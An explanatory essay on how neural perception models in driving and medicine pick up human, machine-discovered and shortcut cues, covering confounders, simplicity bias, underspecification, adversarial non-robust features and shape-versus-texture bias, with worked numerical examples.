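# Human and machine-discovered cues in learned perception for driving and medicine

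## What is a perceptual cue, and when is it human, machine-discovered or a shortcut?

A perception model is a computer program that turns sensor readings, such as a photograph, an X-ray or a laser scan of a street, into a judgement about what is there. Engineers collect many examples labelled with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts a neural network until its outputs match the labels. This has replaced most of the rules that engineers used to write by hand. The procedure does not specify which patterns the network relies on. They may be patterns that a radiologist or a driver uses, patterns that nobody had noticed, or accidents of how the examples were collected. A *cue* is any pattern in the input that changes a model's or a person's judgement.

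A model can score well during development by relying on any of these patterns, but the accidental ones may stop working on the first day of use. In automated driving and medicine, such a failure can injure people.

### One chest X-ray and one street corner

A clinician who reads a chest X-ray first checks the quality of the film. According to *Chest Radiography Pearls in Select Adult Congenital Heart Disease*, the spine should sit midway between the heads of the collarbones, and at least ten ribs should be visible at the back, a sign that the patient breathed in properly. The clinician then compares the width of the heart with the width of the chest, and a heart that takes up more than half counts as enlarged. These are *human cues*, which people, including trained experts, already use for the task.

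The same film holds information that clinicians do not normally read from it. *Prediction of Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus From Chest X-Rays* (Lagari, Farooq and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing model on films from 39,908 patients in Chicago to see whether it could identify those with type 2 diabetes. The model reached an AUC of 0.792. The *AUC* is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of this result probably reflects the patient's age and build, which are partly visible on a film. Demographic data plus body mass index gave 0.766 without the film. Adding the model's output to those records raised the AUC to 0.808, so the film contributed something that the records lacked. A *machine-discovered cue* is a predictive cue that a model learned from data and that people did not use for the task.

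The small metal token on this film is an accident of data collection. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia model that had learned to tell hospitals apart, for example by the token that a particular hospital left on its scans. By combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate, the model predicted pneumonia reasonably well despite having learned little about the disease. It performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals.

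A car waits at a red light in San Francisco while a bus crosses and stops, partly blocking the lane. The light turns green. A human driver relies on the colour of the light, the outline of the bus and any people in view. The driverless-taxi company Waymo has sensors for the same things. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) assigns signs and light colours to cameras, three-dimensional shape to lidar (laser ranging) and speed to radar, which also works through fog and heavy rain.

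Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo described what happened next on the podcast Cheeky Pint. The software detected a pedestrian on the far side of the bus, hidden from every camera. The car slowed and swung wider, and a pedestrian walked out. Dolgov at first suspected noise or coincidence, but it turned out that laser pulses had passed under the bus and reflected very faintly off the person's moving feet. This is one anecdote from a company executive, with no count of how often similar faint returns cause false detections. Moving feet under a vehicle are a *human-interpretable cue*, one that people can recognise and check once it is pointed out, whether or not they used it before. An attentive driver might look for feet under a parked van too.

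A similar coincidence could occur in driving data. Suppose that most footage of people stepping out from behind buses came from one city, where the buses were red. Red paint would then predict a pedestrian in that footage but not in other cities.

The metal token and the red paint are both *shortcuts*, cues that predict the answer in the development data but fail under conditions the system is meant to handle. A *stable cue* keeps the same relation to the answer across all the conditions of intended use. For a driving system, those conditions are the *operational design domain*, which includes the roads, weather and times in which the system is designed to work. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and it always depends on assumed limits to the conditions of that use.

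### Recognisable and reliable are different properties

People often run two questions together: whether they can recognise a cue, and whether the cue stays predictive in use. All four combinations occur.

| | Stays predictive in use | Stops being predictive in use |
|---|---|---|
| **People can recognise it** | The colour of a traffic light | The width of the heart relative to the chest, once bedside films come in; the hospital's metal token |
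| **People cannot readily recognise it** | Whatever in a chest X-ray predicts diabetes (so far, in two quite different populations) | Faint pixel patterns that a tiny change to the image can reverse |

Heart width shows that a human cue can still mislead. On a standard film, the beam enters through the patient's back and the detector sits against the chest, close to the heart. Patients too ill to stand get a bedside film, with the beam coming from the front. *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine* gives three reasons the heart looks wider on a bedside film: it lies near the front of the chest, the X-ray source is closer, and the patient often cannot take a full breath. A normal heart can therefore measure more than half the width of the chest. Clinicians can recognize these films by the shoulder blades lying over the upper lungs, and they discount the measurement. Their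 cue is therefore the ratio of heart width to chest width, combined with a condition on when to trust it.

Doctors have used the cardiothoracic ratio for more than a century, but it is a poor guide to heart enlargement even on films taken with the beam from behind. Simkus, Gutierrez Gimeno and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of cardiothoracic ratio derived from chest radiographs*, excluded films with the beam from the front and compared the ratio with magnetic resonance imaging in 309 patients. The AUC was about 0.6 to 0.7 for the various measures of enlargement. Users can plan around a weak cue if it is equally weak everywhere, but this ratio also shifts with the way staff take the film.

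The bottom right cell comes from work on adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model give a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced these failures to patterns that are highly predictive in standard datasets but brittle and incomprehensible to people. These patterns fit the cell imperfectly, because they carry over to new, ordinary images but fail when someone tampers with the image. Whether they are shortcuts depends on whether tampering is one of the conditions of use, as it is for stop signs, since any passer-by can put a sticker on one.

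Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects the question of whether to trust only the cues that people recognise to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so past success alone cannot show which description will fit the next one. W. V. Quine replied that evolution tuned human perception to similarities that proved useful. Buckner accepts this as a reason to trust human categories by default, but it gives no reason to think that patterns people cannot see will fail. Some of these patterns may be real properties of the world, and others may be artefacts comparable to lens flare, which can also be useful for prediction.

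This seems right, and it gives recognisability a smaller role than usual. Recognisability is mainly useful for checking a model. Someone who learns that a model relies on a metal token can foresee its failure at another hospital before any patient is harmed. If nobody can name the cue, the only way to discover such a failure is to test the model.

### Data, shift and confounders

Developers fit a model on *training data* and score it on *test data* that they held back. Usually they split one collection at random, so both parts come from the same hospitals or the same streets. *External data* come from somewhere else, so they can reveal the effects of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was developed on and the data it is used on. A random split contains no systematic shift, so a model that relies on a shortcut will easily score well on the test data.

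*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted large pretrained models to medical images, and could confirm independent external validation in only 173 (24.5%). In the other studies, a high reported score could reflect a stable cue or a shortcut.

A *confounder* is a factor, such as the hospital or scanner, that is linked to both the input and the label and so creates a misleading association between them. In the pneumonia case, the hospital determined whether a token appeared on the film, and pneumonia rates differed between hospitals, so the token "predicted" the disease. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) names scanner artefacts, acquisition protocols and hospital workflows among the common sources. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*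 (2024) adds signs of treatment, and demographic features where a disease is more common in one group. Some of the resulting cues are easy to see, such as the chest drains, side markers and ink on skin that *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists, but others are not obvious to people.

Careful data collection can remove only some misleading correlations. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, distinguish those that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Waterbirds really do appear mostly against water, so even a representative sample will contain that correlation. If every waterbird photograph in a collection also carries one photographer's signature, that correlation comes from how the photographs were collected, and a better sample would remove it.

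### Uninformative, overfitting, shortcut and intended features

Geirhos and colleagues sort the features a model might use by the range of data on which each one works. Their toy task is to distinguish pictures of stars from those of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right.

- An *uninformative* feature fails even on the training data. "Star if any pixel is white" is useless, since both shapes contain white pixels.
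- An *overfitting* feature gives the right answers on the training data and fails on test data from the same source. Memorising individual pictures would do this.
- A *shortcut* feature passes both and fails on data that differ systematically. Location is one. So is the number of white pixels, because the moons happen to be smaller, and varying the sizes at random defeats it.
- An *intended* feature, here shape, works on all of them.

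A simple three-layer network trained on these pictures learned location. Once the experimenters moved the shapes, its performance fell to random guessing.

Nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the right answer. The preference for shape came from the people who set the task, and Geirhos and colleagues say as much: which rule is intended is "in the eye of the beholder". This is a difficulty for the view, which Waymo expresses, that developers should let data determine what is relevant "rather than brittle human priors". Data can reveal cues that no engineer would have thought of, as the feet under the bus suggest. But when two cues agree on every recorded example, the recordings cannot settle which one to keep. Somebody has to collect examples where the two disagree, or build the preference into the network. (A convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over an image,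 would not have fallen for location.)

Researchers also disagree about what a shortcut is. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find no unified formal definition and describe three in circulation: a feature that fails under distribution shift, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes can break. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a compact version of the first. Split the input into a core part $c$ and a spurious part $s$, and let $y$ be the answer. Then

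$$P_{\text{train}}(y \mid c, s) \neq P_{\text{train}}(y \mid c), \qquad P_{\text{deploy}}(y \mid c, s) = P_{\text{deploy}}(y \mid c).$$

During training, $s$ adds information about the answer beyond what $c$ provides, but in deployment it adds none. Taken literally, this definition is too strict. If the hospital with the token later has the lowest pneumonia rate instead of the highest, the token still carries information, but it misleads a model trained on the old rates. Defining a shortcut by its failure in use covers that case too, and a developer can test for that failure.

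The same cue can be acceptable under one definition and not under another. A pacemaker on a chest film does not cause heart disease, so it fails the causal definition, yet it may well predict heart disease in every hospital that implants pacemakers. That could be good enough for sorting old records, but the cue is worthless for finding patients with undiagnosed heart disease, because they have no pacemaker. A cue can therefore be called "intended" only once someone has stated the use. Steinmann and colleagues point out that if the task in the bird example were to classify habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the distraction. Geirhos and colleagues note that the aim in medicine may be to do better than doctors. A model built for that aim isn't meant to match the human rule.

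### Present, encoded, used

Three claims about a model and a cue sound alike but need different evidence. The cue may be *present* in the data, meaning some model could extract it. A particular model may *encode* the cue, meaning the model's internal numbers carry the information. Or the model's decision may *depend* on the cue.

Studies of race in medical images show why it matters to distinguish between information that is present in an image, encoded by a model and used in its output. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which clinical experts cannot readily do. For Black patients, the AUC was 0.95 to 0.99 on data from the same source and 0.96 to 0.98 on external data, so the X-rays contain information about race. The team then took a model trained only to detect disease, froze it, and fitted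 a new final layer to predict race from its internal values. This reached an AUC of 0.86, so the disease model encoded race even though it wasn't trained to. Neither experiment shows that the disease model's diagnoses depended on race, because its original final layer may have ignored the information the new one used.

To test whether a model depends on a cue, researchers have to change how strongly it encodes that cue and measure the effect. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) did this with age in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*. They trained 125 versions of a model that detects fluid around the lungs, strengthening or suppressing the age information in each, and checked whether the gap in error rates between younger and older patients changed with it. The two were strongly related when the training data had been altered to exaggerate the link between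 age and disease (a rank correlation of 0.67 in magnitude), but not significantly related when the data was balanced for age. Among models that encoded age about equally well, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of life after balanced training and by 47% after biased training. Knowing that a model encodes age therefore tells us very little about how it uses that information.

Their skin-disease model also encoded age strongly, and it missed acne more often in older patients. Changing the age encoding produced no statistically significant change in this gap (p = 0.07). This is only weak evidence against a shortcut, and the method looks only at gaps between groups, so it could miss a dependence on age that doesn't affect those gaps. Still, the test shows that finding an encoded attribute alongside an unfair result doesn't establish that one caused the other.

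Images meant to explain a model's output call for the same caution. An *attribution map* marks the parts of an input that an explanation method credits for the output. *Mask of truth* (2024), which studies glaucoma detection from retinal photographs, warns that a model can focus on the correct region without using the correct feature. A *counterfactual image* is an input that a generative model has altered so that the classifier's output changes. It gives more direct evidence that the classifier depends on a particular pattern, but only if the alteration changed nothing else.

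## Why do neural networks learn cues that people do not use?

Training adjusts a network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the *loss*, which is the average error on the training examples. Human judgement affects the loss only through the labels. The network therefore learns whatever cues reduce the loss, and it tends to learn the easiest ones first.

### Any predictive pattern lowers the loss

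Ilyas and colleagues use a stripped-down classifier that makes the mechanism easy to see. Let the right answer $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, say "disease" or "no disease". A feature $f$ is any function that turns an image $x$ into a number, such as how furry the object looks or how bright one corner is. The classifier gives each feature a weight $w_f$, adds everything up with a constant $b$, and answers with the sign of the total:

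$$C(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(b + \sum_{f} w_f\, f(x)\Big)$$

The simplest possible loss is the average agreement between that total and the right answer, with a minus sign in front:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,y\Big(b + \sum_{f} w_f\, f(x)\Big)\Big]$$

Gradient descent, the standard training method, works out how $L$ responds to a small change in each weight and then moves every weight in the direction that lowers $L$. Here the push on a weight is

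$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_f} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,y\, f(x)\,\big],$$

which is the correlation between the feature and the answer (with features scaled to mean zero and variance one). Nothing else about the feature appears in the formula. It makes no difference whether a doctor could see the pattern, whether the disease causes it, or whether it holds in another hospital. Real losses are more complicated, and real networks build their features during training instead of choosing from a list, but they have the same blind spot.

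Animals in experiments do something similar. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that learned to run a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in wall colour, which was odd because rats see colour poorly. Once the experimenters controlled for smell, the rats could no longer tell the colours apart.

### A scanner mark against a lesion

Suppose a hospital sends its sicker patients to one scanner, which leaves a small mark on every image. Half of the patients in the training data have the disease. The mark matches the diagnosis in 95% of cases. A radiologist would look for a visible lesion instead, which matches in 85% of cases because some lesions are faint and some healthy tissue looks like a lesion. At a new hospital, the mark matches in only 50% of cases, so it carries no information, while the lesion still matches in 85%.

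| Rule | Correct per 1,000 cases, training hospital | Correct per 1,000 cases, new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the mark | 950 (95%) | 500 (50%) |
| Follow the lesion | 850 (85%) | 850 (85%) |

A developer who tests both rules on held-out cases from the first hospital will choose the mark because it scores ten points higher, but at the new hospital it scores 35 points lower than the other rule.

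Using both cues does not make a network safe. If the two cues err independently, the best way to combine them is to weight each by the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$ for the mark and $\ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.73$ for the lesion. Because the mark has the larger weight, the combined rule follows it whenever the cues disagree. The rule therefore gives the same answers as the mark alone, 95% correct at the training hospital and 50% at the new one, and the lesion affects only its confidence. At the training hospital, the model would be 99% confident when the cues agree and 77% confident when they disagree, and both figures would be accurate. At the new hospital, it would be right in 85% of cases where the cues agree and 15% where they disagree.

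Pooling data helps only if a large share of it comes from places like the new hospital. If that share is $q$, the mark agrees with the diagnosis in $0.95 - 0.45q$ of all training cases, which is below the lesion's 85% only when $q$ exceeds 22%.

### Easy cues come first

In this example, the network relies on the mark because it predicts better. But a network can also rely on an easy cue that does not predict better. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of neural networks to rely on the simplest features that reduce the training error, even when more complex features hold useful information.

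The best-known demonstration comes from Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Each image in one class joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, and each image in the other joined a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard image networks all reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone, even though a network trained only on the photographs reached 95.4%. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training and ensembles did not change the outcome in those experiments.

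Shah and colleagues measured the simplicity of each feature in their artificial datasets by counting how many straight-line pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. A feature that separates the classes with a single cut is simpler than one along which the classes alternate in five bands. Networks relied exclusively on the simplest feature present, and adding more of the complex features did not change this.

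*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) replicated the result of the digit-and-photograph test with another network, which scored about 99% when graded on the digits alone. But *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* examined the leading components of the trained networks and found that networks can also respond to the photograph. It is therefore probably too strong to say that networks ignore the complex cue, even for this dataset.

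*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann et al., 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. Experiments that varied the two independently showed that a network can rely on a less predictive feature because it is easier to extract. On more natural image sets, standard vision networks also relied on incidental features more than their predictivity justified.

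Why would availability matter at all, if the loss depends only on predictions? Part of the answer is speed. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) analyses training with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), an approximation that treats a very wide network as fitting a fixed set of patterns. Each pattern $i$ has an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ that sets how fast the network learns it. With a squared-error loss, the error left along that pattern after training time $t$ is

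$$e_i(t) = e_i(0)\, e^{-\lambda_i t}.$$

If the scanner mark has ten times the eigenvalue of the lesion, then by the time training has removed 99% of the error along the mark, it has removed only about 37% of the error along the lesion. In the analysis, shortcut features correspond to large eigenvalues.

Speed alone would only delay the lesion cue. The rest of the answer lies in what happens once the fast cue is in place. Under the logistic loss, which classifiers commonly use, the push on a weight becomes

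$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_f} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y\, f(x)}{1 + e^{m(x)}}\right],$$

where $m(x)$ is large when the network is already confidently right about $x$. An undecided case ($m = 0$) counts at half strength, while a case with $m = 5$ counts at less than one hundredth. After the mark has settled 950 of every 1,000 cases, those cases contribute almost nothing towards learning the lesion. Researchers call this *gradient starvation*. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that the original theory proved something slightly different: the stronger one feature is, the weaker the network's best response to another. It did not explicitly show gradients shrinking over time.

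The same arithmetic also suggests that the network may still learn to use the lesion. The mark is wrong in 50 of the 1,000 training cases, and the lesion gives the right answer in 42 or 43 of those. As the network fits the easy cases, they contribute less to training, so the exceptions make up a growing share of the remaining training signal. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that in capable models this can overcome simplicity bias. It requires exceptions, and the digit-and-photograph test has none. The network must also learn the lesion from those few cases instead of memorising them one by one.

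Researchers disagree about whether the bias comes from the training method or the design of the network. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes work showing that networks with random, untrained weights already favour simple functions because of components such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In a compatible theoretical result, Hermann and colleagues find that a network with one layer of ReLUs must have a shortcut bias, while a purely linear network need not. If the bias does come from the network's design, a better training algorithm alone will not remove it.

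Much of this evidence comes from images made for the experiments. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that "feature" has no general, rigorous definition, so experimenters build datasets in which the features are obvious. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* examines tasks closer to practice, in which surface texture determines the class. Its networks learned from a few coarse components of the image, although the many fine components predicted the class better. The networks could learn the fine components once the coarse ones no longer competed with them.

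### When more data helps

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression. The task is to send the labels to someone who already has the images, using the shortest message that contains a rule and corrections for the cases the rule gets wrong. A complicated rule takes longer to describe, but it is described only once, whereas better predictions shorten the corrections a little for every case. A complicated cue therefore shortens the whole message only above a certain amount of data. On a partly synthetic benchmark, neural networks moved from feature to feature in the same order as an ideal compressor.

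In the scanner example, the corrections take about 0.286 bits per case with the mark alone and 0.205 with the lesion added. If describing what a lesion looks like takes 10,000 extra bits (an invented figure), adding the lesion reduces the total number of bits only after roughly 123,000 cases.

Marty and colleagues identify some conditions in which more data keeps a network from relying on a trivial shortcut, and others in which less data keeps it from relying on an unreliable cue that is too complex to be worth learning from a small sample. The scanner mark fits neither case because it is both simpler than the lesion and more predictive in the training hospital. With more data from that hospital, the network would add the lesion to its rule but never drop the mark.

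### Equal scores, different cues

Suppose better images raise the lesion's agreement with the diagnosis to 95%, the same as the mark's. A network that follows the mark and one that follows the lesion could then score the same on every test at the first hospital. At the new hospital, the network that follows the mark would be right half the time, and the one that follows the lesion would be right 95% of the time. Networks could likewise score the same on the star-and-moon pictures in which location, size and shape all gave the right answer, whichever of those cues they followed.

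*Underspecification* means that the data and the training procedure do not determine which of several equally good models comes out. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) brought the problem to prominence in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) summarises their paper as showing that models that perform equally well in training but behave differently in deployment are pervasive across machine learning.

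Underspecification means that models using different cues can score equally well, so the scores don't determine which cues a model learns. Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn the simpler ones. Together they make a high test score weak evidence of which cues a model uses. A developer who retrains an approved model on the same data, but from different random starting weights, also cannot assume that the new version uses the same cues as the old one.

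### Useful features and robustly useful features

So far the unwanted cue has been something a person could spot. To define the brittle patterns that people cannot see, Ilyas and colleagues start from the correlation that drives training. A feature is *$\rho$-useful*, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution the examples come from. If the scanner mark and the lesion each take the value $+1$ or $-1$, their usefulness is $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.90$ and $0.85 - 0.15 = 0.70$. At the new hospital the mark's usefulness is zero.

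A feature is *$\gamma$-robustly useful*, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it stays useful when an adversary makes the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes, usually ones too small for a person to notice. A *useful, non-robust feature* passes the first test and fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$.

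A feature can be robust in this sense without being stable, because the definition covers small changes to one image but not a move to another hospital. A metal token on an X-ray, for example, remains detectable after any imperceptible change to the pixels, so it can be robustly useful by this definition and still be a shortcut.

To test whether non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They took a photograph, say of a dog, and picked a different target class, say "cat". They altered the photograph imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier identified it as a cat, then labeled it "cat". They trained a new network only on such images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

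They made two versions, one with the target class drawn at random and one with it determined by the original class, so that every dog, for example, was labelled "cat". CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, so random guessing is right 10% of the time. Restricted ImageNet is a simplified version of the much larger ImageNet collection.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
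|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the training set in the last row, everything a person can see is paired with the wrong label. A network that had learned to recognise cats from the visible shapes in dog pictures labelled "cat" would call real dogs cats. Yet the network recognised ordinary photographs at more than four times the rate of guessing, so it must have learned from the invisible alterations, and those must resemble something in ordinary photographs of cats.

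### Real patterns, bugs or artefacts?

Within months, Goh (2019) tested this conclusion in *Robust Feature Leakage* by checking whether the alterations carried faint traces of visible features. A simple linear model using only provably robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-label set, so ordinary features explain part of that result. The same method reached only 6.81% with the fixed-label set, which is below chance, so the test did not undermine the more important result.

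Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some invisible patterns that fool a network carry no useful information about what an image shows. Nakkiran searched for alterations that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same data from different random starts. These alterations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard alterations. A network trained on images altered this way, with the fixed wrong labels, scored 2.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so the alterations had taught it nothing that helped it classify them. The experiment also illustrates underspecification, because the networks shared a design and a dataset but differed in which tiny changes would flip their answers.

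Nakkiran also called the definition of non-robust features vacuous, because every distribution has some under that definition. Ilyas and colleagues conceded that bugs exist. Their narrower claim, which seems correct, was that useful non-robust features also exist, so fixing bugs will not eliminate the vulnerability.

Buckner distinguishes *artefacts* from both signal and noise. An artefact is a regular pattern produced by the interaction between the world and the instrument. During a stay in Germany, Buckner got visual migraines only when cycling through one forest on sunny days, probably because of light flickering through the trees. The shimmering shape in Buckner's vision perfectly predicted that Buckner was in the forest, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

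An artefact can be harmless or even useful to someone who knows where it comes from, but dangerous to someone who misreads it. Other invisible patterns are real, such as the plumage colours of some birds that most people cannot see. Buckner suggests three ways to tell artefacts from real patterns: working out which design choices produce which features, checking whether very different methods find the same feature, and intervening on the feature to see whether anything in the world changes.

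The experiment with altered images cannot settle this dispute because its training and test photographs came from the same collection. If cat pictures in that collection tended to come from certain cameras or to have been compressed with certain software, traces of the camera or software would predict "cat" in both the training and test photographs.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, carried out something close to Buckner's second suggestion. They trained three methods that learn without labels on images containing only non-robust features. One method matches differently altered copies of the same image, one fills in hidden patches, and one removes added noise. They measured how well a simple classifier performed on what each method had learned, relative to what the same method learned from normal images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest relative score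 across all methods, including ordinary training with labels, was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. On a second dataset, the figures were 0.134 and 0.672. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts peculiar to one way of learning.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. A method that learns to fill in missing patches gains little accuracy by encoding a faint pattern, even one that closely tracks the label, because the pattern barely affects the picture. Failing such a test is evidence against a pattern but does not show that it is an artefact, since a faint trace of diabetes in a chest X-ray might also fail.

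More recent work has described one way in which a network could manufacture such vulnerabilities. A network usually represents more features than it has internal dimensions, so their directions overlap, an arrangement called *superposition*. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the value that the network reads for feature $j$ as

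$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i),$$

where $a_i$ is how active feature $i$ is and $v_i$ is its direction. The sum is crosstalk. In ordinary images few features are active at once, so it stays small. An attacker can nudge many features a little, each in the direction whose crosstalk favours the wrong class. In small networks built for the purpose, the attacks that a standard search found matched the ones this theory predicts almost exactly, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be identical). Attacks passed between models 5% of the time when the models arranged their features differently and 98% of the time when the arrangements converged. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found about twice as much interference in ordinary networks as in networks trained to resist attack.

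Crosstalk is an artefact in Buckner's sense, and it weakens one argument for real features. Ilyas and colleagues took the transfer of attacks between networks as a sign that the networks share real patterns, but similar training data can also give networks similar crosstalk. Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability, alongside the older explanation. Crosstalk alone does not explain as clearly how a network trained on mislabelled dogs could recognise real cats. Most likely, real patterns and artefacts both exist, and predictive success on one collection of images cannot distinguish them.

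### How far do human and network vision differ?

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues studied convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used software to give an object of one class the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and recorded whether people and networks named the shape or the texture. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues report in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) that people chose the shape for 99% of these images, while most of the 76 networks they tested did so for only 10% to 20%. The usual conclusion was that people recognise objects by shape and networks by texture.

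*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes this. The borrowed texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more area than the shape. It also carried colours and bits of outline. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. A forced choice between two conflicting cues shows which is more conspicuous, but not which one an observer depends on in an ordinary picture.

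Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces, using a 3 by 3 grid for global shape and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape. They reduced texture by smoothing surfaces while keeping edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and twelve networks sorted the altered pictures into 16 classes. The table shows what share of its original accuracy each observer kept.

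| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 93% | 42% | 90% | 96% |
| DeiT | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Shuffling the pieces leaves texture intact, so a network that relied mainly on texture should still have performed well. The basic ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, fell to 28%. This is good evidence against the view that networks rely mainly on texture, though the seams between the pieces may have caused some of the drop. Comparing the table's columns is riskier because, by the experimenters' measures, smoothing left about half of the texture in place, while fine shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. The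 networks may therefore depend on texture more than the table suggests.

EfficientNetV2 and DeiT show underspecification on real photographs. Both classified 93.2% of the unaltered photographs correctly, but without local shape, one kept 42% of its accuracy and the other kept 73%.

Subramanian and colleagues compared the scales of detail that people and networks use. *Spatial frequency* measures how finely a pattern varies. It is low for broad outlines and high for fur or grain. The team added noise to one frequency band at a time and measured how much was needed to reduce accuracy to 50%. If noise in a band barely reduces accuracy, the person or network was not using that band. Other researchers have used a related approach to compare networks with radiologists reading mammograms.

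The 14 people relied on a band one octave wide, meaning its highest frequency is twice its lowest. Earlier studies had found a similarly narrow band when people read letters. Every network used a wider band, from 2.3 octaves (a factor of about five) to almost six (a factor of more than 60). Noise too fine or too coarse to affect a person can therefore impair a network. Networks with narrower bands also tended to classify images by shape rather than texture, and three properties of the band together accounted for 51% of the variation in this tendency. This correlation does not show that narrowing the band would change the tendency.

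*Adversarial training*, which teaches a network to resist imperceptible alterations, widened the band further. The wider band makes the network less like a person, but its resistance to such alterations makes it more like one, since people are also largely immune to them, so human-likeness is evidently not a single quantity.

The evidence suggests that greater accuracy does not by itself make a network's cues more human, and that the training signal matters more. In the comparison by Burgert and colleagues, a modern training recipe brought the same ResNet50 much closer to people, although its accuracy on the unaltered pictures was slightly lower (93.1% against 95.4%). Part of that gap may arise because the experimenters chose pictures that a ResNet50 classified confidently. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, came closest to people on every kind of disruption except colour,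 where another network was slightly closer. Burgert and colleagues also cite 2023 work by Muttenthaler and others, who argued that agreement with human concepts depends more on what a network learns from than on its size. Other studies they cite found that even robust networks make different mistakes from people. The largest network in the comparison has 88 million parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards, so these results may not carry over to the biggest current models.

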